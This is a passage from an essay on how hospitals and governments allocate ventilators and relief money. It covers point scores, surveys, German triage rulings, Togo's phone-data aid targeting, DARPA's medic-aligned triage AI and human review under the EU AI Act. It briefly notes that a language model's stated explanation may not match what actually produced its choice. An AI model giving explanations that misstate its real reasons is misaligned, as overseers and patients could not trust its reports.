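- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

The table applies these conditions to a hospital that publishes a point score, and to one that describes its patients to a language model and asks it who should go first.

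| Condition | Published point score | Language model with no written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can read the points, but the hospital must also publish its reasons for them | There is no list of weights to read, and the model's explanation may not match what produced its choice |
| Relevance | People can dispute each item, such as a deduction for a deprived neighbourhood | An irrelevant fact may affect the ranking without anyone noticing |
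| Revision and appeals | A committee can change one number and see which patients move up or down | Retraining the model to correct one priority may alter others |
| Enforcement | An auditor can add up the points again | An auditor has no agreed rule to compare with the choice |

The framework requires more than publishing the weights. The weights from the kidney survey are public and precise, but the only explanation for them is that they fit respondents' choices. Pittsburgh publishes its reasons, but patients cannot use its appeals to challenge its own framework, so they would need another way to do that.

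A hospital could bring the language model closer to meeting the conditions by writing a policy, publishing the reasons for it, instructing the model to follow it and checking a sample of decisions against it. Patients could then appeal against the policy, and an auditor would have a standard for judging decisions. The model's own priorities could still affect cases that the policy did not cover, so the hospital would need to look for those cases in particular. A developer can also publish the principles it trains a model to follow. This lets people criticise the principles, but only testing can show whether the model follows them.

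Critics object that the framework doesn't settle what to decide, because it is hard to say which reasons are relevant. Battisti and Mannelli propose that a reason should at least be general and impartial, rest on clearly stated assumptions, contain no logical fallacy and fit the evidence. But saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and helping whoever has had the least healthy life all meet this standard. Three regions that each chose a different one of these aims could follow the procedure perfectly and give the ventilator to B, A and C respectively.

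Defenders can accept this, since the framework is meant for people who still disagree after discussion. It also usefully excludes secret favours and rules that nobody is willing to defend. The phrase "fair-minded people" is a bigger problem. Williams considers C's illness a relevant reason to count her future years at 0.6, but Harris considers this double jeopardy. If the organisers rule out Williams's reason at the start, they have settled a moral dispute while claiming only to run a fair process. If they allow both reasons, the process provides no way to choose between them, and the decision falls to whoever has the final vote.

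### From majority preference to authority

People who train allocation software on surveys may be tempted by a short argument:

1. Most people would treat patient X before patient Y.
2. A public health service should do what most people would choose.
3. So software working for that service should put X first.

One defence of the second step is that majorities tend to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this when people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If 101 people judge a question independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. A widely shared prejudice makes people less likely to be right and their errors less independent, so a large sample doesn't protect against it.

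Another defence of following survey results is that people are entitled to govern themselves even when they are wrong. This supports elections and public debate, where people know they are making a collective decision. It gives much less support to following a survey, because the respondents never proposed a rule and nobody is accountable for the result.

Letting the majority set the priorities is hard to justify when the majority is prejudiced against a minority. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population. When a minority patient and another patient have equal medical prospects, 70% of everyone else would put the minority patient second, and every member of the minority objects. Then 66.5% of the whole population (0.95 × 0.7) would favour the penalty. Software that followed the majority would put the minority patient second in every such tie, even though only two-thirds of people favour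 doing so.

A designer could delete the information about who belongs to the minority, but other data, such as postcodes, might still reveal it. The majority in this example would also oppose the deletion, so a designer who goes ahead must be relying on a principle that can overrule majority preferences. Anyone who approves of the deletion therefore rejects the second step of the argument as it stands.

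The survey could instead ask people to choose a rule without knowing which group they would belong to, but this might not lead them to reject the penalty. In a tie between a minority patient and another patient, one of them gets the ventilator whichever rule applies. Someone equally likely to be either patient therefore has a 50% chance of getting it under both the coin toss and the penalty. If they care only about their average chance, they have no reason to object to the penalty. To reject it, they would have to fear ending up in the worst position, as Rawls expected people to, or think it wrong to treat anyone as an inferior.

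Another proposal would remove the prejudice by counting what people want for themselves and ignoring what they want others to be denied. But a survey about two strangers collects only opinions about what other people should get, so the proposal would discard every answer, generous or hostile, and leave nothing to train on.

A more promising approach is to set limits first, through a constitution or equality law, and use public opinion only within them. A legislature could then consult surveys on whether to count lives saved or years of life saved, but not on whether a minority's lives matter less. If it went against a large majority on the first question, it would owe the public an explanation.

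Prejudice against disabled patients may enter decisions more easily through medical estimates than through open hostility. In Keßler and Krumpal's ventilator survey, disability made almost no difference to people's choices on average, but a doctor may still assume that a disabled patient will recover badly. Such assumptions were one of the main concerns in the German case.

### The German triage rulings

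When COVID-19 reached Germany, no statute governed who should get intensive care in a shortage, though doctors had recommendations from their professional associations. In June 2020, nine people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the lack of legal guidance left them at risk of discrimination (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

In an order of 16 December 2021, published on 28 December, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature, by doing nothing about triage, had breached its duty to protect disabled people from discrimination by third parties. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability. According to the order's English headnotes, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), this ban covers indirect discrimination and also gives rise to the state's duty to protect.

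The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) explains why the doctors' recommendations were not enough. The recommendations had no legal force. They forbade ranking patients by disability but treated serious additional illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects, and the court feared that doctors might confuse disability with either. They also did not make clear that "likelihood of surviving" meant surviving the acute illness, not living many years afterwards. The law had to ensure that doctors considered only short-term survival.

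The court left the legislature to decide how to do this. The legislature could write criteria into law, require more than one person to make each decision, or improve training. The court said that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but does not stop a legislature from defining criteria for allocating scarce treatment. It also left final responsibility for medical assessments with the attending doctors.

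The federal parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Protection Against Infection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and had to disregard disability, age and frailty. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

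The statute also banned ex-post triage, so doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to treat another. If a patient on a ventilator had a 10% chance of survival and a new arrival had an 80% chance, the first would keep it, even though moving it would save 0.7 more lives on average. The ban protected patients from losing treatment they had already started, but it also made survival depend on who arrived first.

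Fourteen doctors challenged the statute together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the Federal Constitutional Court's order of 23 September 2025 declared section 5c void and incompatible with occupational freedom. The court published its decision on 4 November.

The doctors' argument from freedom of conscience failed because, as the Library of Congress explains, they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. Their argument from occupational freedom succeeded. That freedom includes a doctor's choice of treatment, and only a law that meets all the constitution's requirements can restrict it. Section 5c did not meet them because the constitution leaves such rules to Germany's states unless it gives the federal legislature the power to make them, and the court found no such power here. Two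 of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the rule's content was acceptable.

*Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hessian medical journal *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, claimed that a statute can never regulate triage, because each decision needs an individual medical and ethical judgement. By contrast, Pantazis (2025), health spokesman for the Social Democrats in the federal parliament, called it an essential feature of democracy that even such sensitive questions are decided within the constitutional order.

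The ruling only partly supports the editorial. It confirms that a triage law restricts doctors' freedom and therefore needs a proper legal basis. But the 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands, and the court suggested that the states could pass rules like section 5c. Individual judgement is also compatible with a statute, since doctors working under section 5c still had to estimate each patient's chance of survival, although they could not add criteria of their own.

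In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once. The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that emergency treatment might come to depend on where a patient lived.

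By June 2026, four and a half years after the first ruling, the states still had no agreed replacement. That month, the conference of state health ministers resolved without opposition that Germany needs a statute to protect disabled people from discrimination when lifesaving resources run short and to give doctors legal certainty (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). The ministers also called for a legal opinion on whether the states could act themselves or whether a federal law was necessary.

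### Disputes about justice and disputes about procedure

One way to tell disputes about justice from disputes about procedure is to imagine that the procedure someone opposes has produced the rule they want. The Hessian editorial opposes any triage statute, so it would presumably still object to the procedure if the statute copied the doctors' own recommendations. Harris would reject a rule that maximised QALYs as unjust, whether it came from a parliament, a committee of doctors or a survey. Battisti and Mannelli deliberately take no side between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life. Two ethicists who both want to save the most lives could still disagree about whether a minister should have the final say.

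The Disability Council disagrees with the medical societies about the consultations and the rule. It wants an equal part in the consultations. Its proposed rule, like section 5c, allows doctors to consider only short-term survival, but it would forbid them to compare patients' chances once several patients have a real chance of surviving.

Doctors could then no longer use B's higher chance of survival as a reason to choose B over A and C. The Council's paper does not say how they should choose instead. A lottery with equal odds would save fewer lives on average than giving B the ventilator. Giving the Council more seats might change which rule wins, but people would still disagree about whether protection against biased estimates is worth the extra deaths.

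Some disputes belong to both kinds. Broome's weighted lottery is a procedure, but he argues that fairness itself requires it. A disabled patient may also believe that the state owes her a say in the rule, and that a rule written without her wrongs her even if she would have voted for it. A hospital could answer her complaint by reopening the decision, even if it ended up with the same weights. That would not answer Harris, who objects to the weights themselves.

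## Whether the decision may be handed to a machine

Suppose the region has used a procedure that patients, doctors and voters all accept, and has chosen to save the most lives. It still has to decide how much of the work to give to software, which could rank patients for a triage officer or assign the ventilators itself.

### Three degrees of delegation

A system that advises makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person decides. A system that decides unless overridden acts on its recommendation if nobody objects within a set time, say ten minutes. A system that decides alone acts before anyone can review the individual case, though people still choose the system and its rule and can switch it off.

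*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes an advisory system that its developers want to remain a supportive tool for expert responders. By contrast, a US military research programme has aimed for "human-off-the-loop delegation" since April 2025, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors.

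A system's official degree of autonomy can differ from its real one. If a triage officer accepts every recommendation, an advisory system is in effect deciding alone. UPMC's drug lotteries, whose odds staff had set beforehand, are among the least troubling cases of a system deciding alone.

### The argument from speed, stress and testing

The case for handing over the decision runs roughly as follows:

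1. In a crisis, people have to allocate resources faster than they can deliberate.
2. People under stress treat similar cases differently.
3. A rule that somebody has tested in advance does better than improvisation.
4. A machine can apply a tested rule quickly, and in the same way every time.
5. So in a crisis, a machine should make the decision.

The claim about speed is true of some crises. With forty casualties and six ambulances, there may be only minutes to decide. But Pittsburgh's triage team allows itself 90 minutes for a first assessment, which is enough time for a person to check a recommendation. Hospitals also lose time waiting for information such as late blood test results, which faster software would not speed up. In relief programmes, the difficulty is the number of decisions, because a clerk who could assess one application carefully could not do the same for 150,000 in a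 few weeks.

The claim about stress is plausible, but the effects of stress are hard to separate from ordinary disagreement. Trump and colleagues report that many hospitals fell back on ad hoc criteria during COVID-19, so similar patients may well have fared differently in different places. But the physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study also disagreed about written cases, with no emergency in progress. Some machines are inconsistent too, since rewording a case can change a language model's choice.

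How much a tested rule improves on improvisation depends on the test results. In the 2023 simulation of New York's rule, reallocating ventilators, which a machine would have done faster, may have increased deaths.

Even if all these claims are true, the first three only support having a rule, which a nurse could apply with a printed chart. A machine adds something only if it can do what the nurse can't, such as use far more data or compare thousands of ways to divide the supply. A cash programme in West Africa gives some idea of how much the extra data can help.

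### Phone data and relief money in Togo

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, after lockdown orders stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The government first used a fixed rule, paying people around the capital, Lomé, whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. About 510,000 people received roughly US$10 every two weeks.

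A later expansion to Togo's 100 poorest cantons, its smallest administrative units, had enough money for only 29% of the people there. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) explain how they helped the government choose the recipients. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the poorest cantons, then surveyed 8,915 phone users and trained a model to predict poverty from how people used their phones. Subscribers with the lowest predicted wealth qualified.

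Registration, eligibility and payment were all digital, so the system decided on individual applicants almost by itself. But the government had already set the priority, which was to help the poorest people in the poorest places, and the model predicted who they were.

The table gives each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that it wrongly leaves out. The second column comes from a simulation of a nationwide programme.

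| How the programme chooses recipients | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |

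In the rural programme, the phone method reached 47 of every 100 people in the poorest group, while choosing the poorest cantons would have reached 33. Aiken and colleagues report that the phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with geographic methods. The 4% comes from the national simulation, where the error fell from 52% to 50%, and the reduction in the rural programme was between 13% and 21%. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, wrongly attributes the whole range to the rural programme.

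Choosing recipients by occupation did slightly better than the phone method in one setting and nearly as well in the other. In the national simulation, giving all the money to agricultural workers left out 48% of the poorest, compared with 50% for the phone method. An official could apply that rule from the voter register and explain it in one sentence. In the rural programme, choosing by occupation would have cut the error from 70% under a random draw to 59%, which is about two-thirds of the phone method's improvement.

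However, Aiken and colleagues worked out the better occupation rule from survey data, and a government without such data might not have found it. Togo's own rule, written for city workers in a lockdown, would have done worse in the countryside than choosing people at random. Machine learning seems to help most when people have few obvious differences. Aiken and colleagues found larger gains from it when everyone in the programme lived in similar places, and when the aim was to find the very poorest.

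The model and the phone records also had to be recent. When either was about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic methods. An authority that built such a system years before an emergency and did not update it could lose most of the benefit.

The rural figures also have a weakness, because nobody measured household consumption. The team instead compared each method with a poverty estimate, based on other facts about the household, that captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption. If Togo could have used a full household register, conventional methods would have done better. In the national simulation, a perfectly calibrated poverty test left out only 37% of the poorest.

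Many people missed out before the algorithm could score them. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. If these losses were independent of the algorithm's 53% error, only about 14 in every 100 of the poorest would have been paid (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47), even if everyone had a phone and a voter card. A perfect algorithm would have raised that to 29, as would persuading 85% of people to try to register with the same algorithm. These figures are rough because the losses overlap.

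Not owning a phone was also a barrier. In rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men owned one. Aiken and colleagues found that the algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but their audit covered only households whose phone use they could match to the survey. They recommend using phone data to supplement other methods, and a test in Afghanistan supports this. According to *Poverty Mapping*, phone and survey data together ranked an eligible household there above an ineligible one about 78% of the time.

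### Systems that share a medic's priorities

Togo's government knew whom it wanted to help, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, is studying decisions where experts disagree about whom to help. According to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), its In the Moment programme aims for algorithms that people trust to make difficult decisions independently, particularly in battlefield triage. The researchers are studying whether people are more willing to delegate to a system aligned with individual humans, according to DARPA's *In the Moment*.

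The researchers first measure how a medic decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents an early set of test scenarios, in which each answer shows a high or low level of some attribute of the decision-maker, such as aversion to risk. The researchers drew the attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. More recent work has used these four:

- Merit focus: how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
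- Affiliation focus: how far the medic favours patients connected with their own unit.
- Personal safety: how far the medic protects themselves when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far the medic looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

In Kitware's system, a language model then rates how strongly each choice expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the choice closest to the medic's own scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medic scores 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. The choice to treat an innocent bystander first is rated 0.9 and 0.1. The choice to first treat a soldier from the medic's unit, who caused the explosion, is rated 0.2 and 0.9. The gaps add up to 0.2 for the bystander and 1.3 for the soldier, so the system picks the bystander. If the medic instead scores 0.2 and 0.8, the gaps are 1.4 and 0.1, and the system picks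 the soldier.

Kitware (2025) measured success with an alignment score, which is 1 minus the gap between the system's average level of an attribute and the target. Aligned systems scored 31% better on average than an unaligned baseline. But matching an average is a weak test, because it doesn't check individual choices. If a medic's target for merit is 0.5, a system that ignores merit in half its choices and considers only merit in the other half gets a perfect score, although the medic might disagree with many of those choices.

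In the latest study, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues asked 64 military medical personnel to rate their trust in decision-makers with different levels of alignment. Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

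That figure matches the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes the target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a much stronger result, since someone can prefer one system to another without wanting to use either.

British trials in October 2025 used the same methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, explains that participants reviewed decisions attributed to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. This method tests whether people trust decisions like their own, but not whether they would still delegate after learning that a machine had made them. As of March 2026, Dstl had not published the findings. Neither the American results nor the British account shows whether aligned systems save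 more lives.

A medic's priorities may also be wrong. *ALIGN* (2025), a related study, gives an example of a system set to weigh moral desert, which treats a person who tried to stop a theft before treating the thief, on grounds of "moral merit". The American Medical Association's code would not allow a doctor to rank patients by social worth. On the battlefield, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could reproduce an unlawful choice. Measuring these attributes helps predict whom medics will trust, but does not justify acting on them.

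*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should consider the system's accuracy and the actions open to it, as well as its alignment. Suppose an officer choosing between two patients picks the one she would choose on a correct view of the facts 70% of the time. A system picks the patient its priorities favour 90% of the time, but in one case in ten those priorities are the opposite of hers. The system will pick the patient she would want 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so she does better by delegating.

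Now suppose that the cases where their priorities differ each affect ten times as many lives. Weighted by lives, the officer scores 1.33 per case and the system 0.91, so she should not delegate everything. She could still delegate the other nine-tenths of cases if she could recognise them in advance. The paper similarly concludes that a system needs near-perfect alignment to be trusted with every kind of problem, but might not need it to be trusted with a particular kind.

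### Whether anyone would be answerable

Even an accurate system will sometimes let the wrong patient die. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the resulting problem a "responsibility gap", and Sparrow raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons. Applied to ventilators, the argument is roughly this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a wrongful death only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
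2. Engineers cannot foresee every decision of a system that learns from data, and hospital staff cannot prevent a decision that nobody reviews.
3. Blaming the machine makes no sense.
4. So there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

One reply is that the hospital could foresee that the system would make some mistakes, even if not this one. It is therefore responsible for installing the system, just as it would be for putting an untrained nurse in charge of a ward. This argument works well against a hospital that skipped the tests, but less well against one that tested thoroughly and had a failure no reasonable test would have revealed.

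But a patient can also die after a careful doctor follows a good protocol, and people accept that nobody is to blame. The family may mainly want someone to explain what happened, pay compensation and prevent it from happening again. The law can require the hospital to do all three without proof that anyone was at fault.

*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* questions whether passing tests is enough to justify letting a machine make clinical decisions. Licensing boards, malpractice courts and peer review all need an identifiable person to hold to account, and a machine can do well in any examination without being such a person. The paper therefore argues that some clinical decisions should stay under human authority however capable the systems become.

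A hospital could partly close the responsibility gap by naming one person to answer for the system before it is switched on. That person can read and defend the rule if the system applies a published score, but if it is a model that nobody can inspect, they will be responsible for decisions they can neither predict nor explain. The gap therefore depends at least as much on how well people understand the system as on whether a person or a machine makes the final decision.

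### What the patient is owed

Another objection is that the patient is owed reasons from a person. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) often said that some decisions need a "human touch". Some thought that excluding people from the decision devalued the recipient, and that human involvement brought respect and emotional understanding.

There is a good argument that a hospital has such a duty, although these reactions do not prove it. A family should be able to put its case to somebody who can recognise a mistake and act on it. A machine could still make the original decision. A doctor could then tell the family that the patient had more than a 75% risk of dying even on a ventilator, and check the figure if they disputed it.

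This solution works only if a person can explain why the system reached its result. Togo's model scored people using a complex function of their phone use, so an official could have told a rejected applicant little more than that his calls resembled those of richer people. Under the occupation rule, the official could have said that farm workers came first, and the applicant could have answered that he was one. The objection therefore applies to opaque systems even when they only advise, because a doctor who follows an unexplained recommendation has no better reasons to give.

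### The same mistake in every hospital

A single system used in every hospital can repeat the same mistakes in all of them. Suppose ten hospitals each make 100 difficult decisions. Their doctors get 10% wrong, and the mistakes fall on different kinds of case. A shared system gets only 5% wrong, but all its mistakes concern patients with the same rare lung disease. The total falls from 100 mistakes to 50, but a patient with that disease would now be wrongly turned down at all ten hospitals. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* similarly saw people as more variable than algorithms, and a second person as another chance of a favourable decision.

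Mistakes are easier to find and correct when hospitals share one system, though. If it wrongly refuses fifty patients with the same disease, the refusals form a pattern in the pooled records, and one change to the system could end them. Ten hospitals making different mistakes would each have to discover their own. Shared mistakes will only be corrected this way if somebody looks for such patterns and has the power to suspend the system.

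If AI systems apply the same values in every hospital, those values are easier to defend if a legislature chose them than if they came from how one supplier trained its model. The In the Moment programme avoids imposing one set of values by matching the system's decisions to those of individual medics, but a wounded soldier's treatment could then depend on which medic's profile the system was using.

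### Human review

The usual compromise is to have a person review the machine's recommendations. This appears to combine the machine's speed with human judgement, and it leaves somebody responsible. But the reviewer may accept bad recommendations, which is called over-reliance, or override good ones.

Suppose a system chooses correctly between two patients in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts every choice leaves the total at 90. A reviewer who corrects five of the ten mistakes but also overturns nine of the 90 correct choices lowers it to 86, which is worse than having no reviewer.

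More generally, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of mistakes the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct choices she overturns, and all mistakes are equally serious, review improves the result only if:

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

When the system's error rate, *e*, is 10%, a human reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a mistake as a correct choice. When *e* is 2%, she has to be more than 49 times as likely. As the system improves, a reviewer with the same skills therefore becomes more likely to make things worse.

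Doctors also face pressure to follow a machine's recommendation, even one they doubt. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues in *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026) that receiving a recommendation changes a doctor's position. The recommendation frames the case, often with the hospital's approval behind it, and she may have to justify rejecting it but not accepting it. If the patient dies after she follows it, responsibility can be spread among her, the hospital and the supplier, but if the patient dies after she rejects it, she may look reckless.

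This argument concerns incentives and does not measure how often doctors give in to them. McVay and colleagues' results add a reason for concern, because participants trusted systems more when the systems' priorities resembled their own. A medic who prefers her own unit may be the least likely to notice that the system is biased the same way. But the reported results cover trust and delegation, not how often medics would catch a mistake.

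One way to reduce over-reliance is to hide the recommendation. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines Canada's software for sorting applications for temporary resident visas. According to the government's impact assessment, officers keep their discretion and will see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis. This protects their judgement from the software's influence but also prevents them from correcting its analysis. A hospital could instead have a triage officer rank the patients first, then show her the system's ranking so that she reconsiders only the cases where the two differ. That takes more time, which a crisis does not allow if the argument from speed is right.

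Time matters even more when the system acts unless someone objects. If it lists twelve patients at once and gives the officer ten minutes to object, she has 50 seconds for each patient but is still officially responsible for all twelve decisions.

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. The officer who learns that a patient was paralysed by a nurse's mistake and needs the ventilator for only a day has good grounds to depart from a score that ignores both facts. An officer who has no such information and simply feels differently about the risk estimate has weaker grounds. A hospital could ask officers to record the missing fact whenever they override, and then study whether those decisions turned out well, though its records would again contain nothing about the patients it turned away.

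### The EU's rules on triage systems

European law relies heavily on human oversight. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that evaluate emergency calls or prioritise emergency dispatch, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that, under draft guidelines, one such module can make a larger system high-risk. Adding a triage ranking to a hospital's bed-management system might therefore bring the whole system under these duties.

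The same annex covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits and services. For example, the European Commission says that a public authority's system for evaluating whether people qualify for health screening is high-risk. A European version of Novissi would probably be high-risk too.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This seems to rule out a system that nobody can monitor or stop, but the wording does not obviously require a person to approve every decision. A system that acts unless overridden might comply if the officer has a real chance to intervene, but it would be hard to call the oversight effective if the officer had only fifty seconds per patient.

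These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law published in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Until then, a hospital that introduces a triage system has to follow other laws, such as those on discrimination, but not the Act's requirement of effective human oversight. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so even after that date it would not require a person to oversee a triage system built solely for the battlefield.
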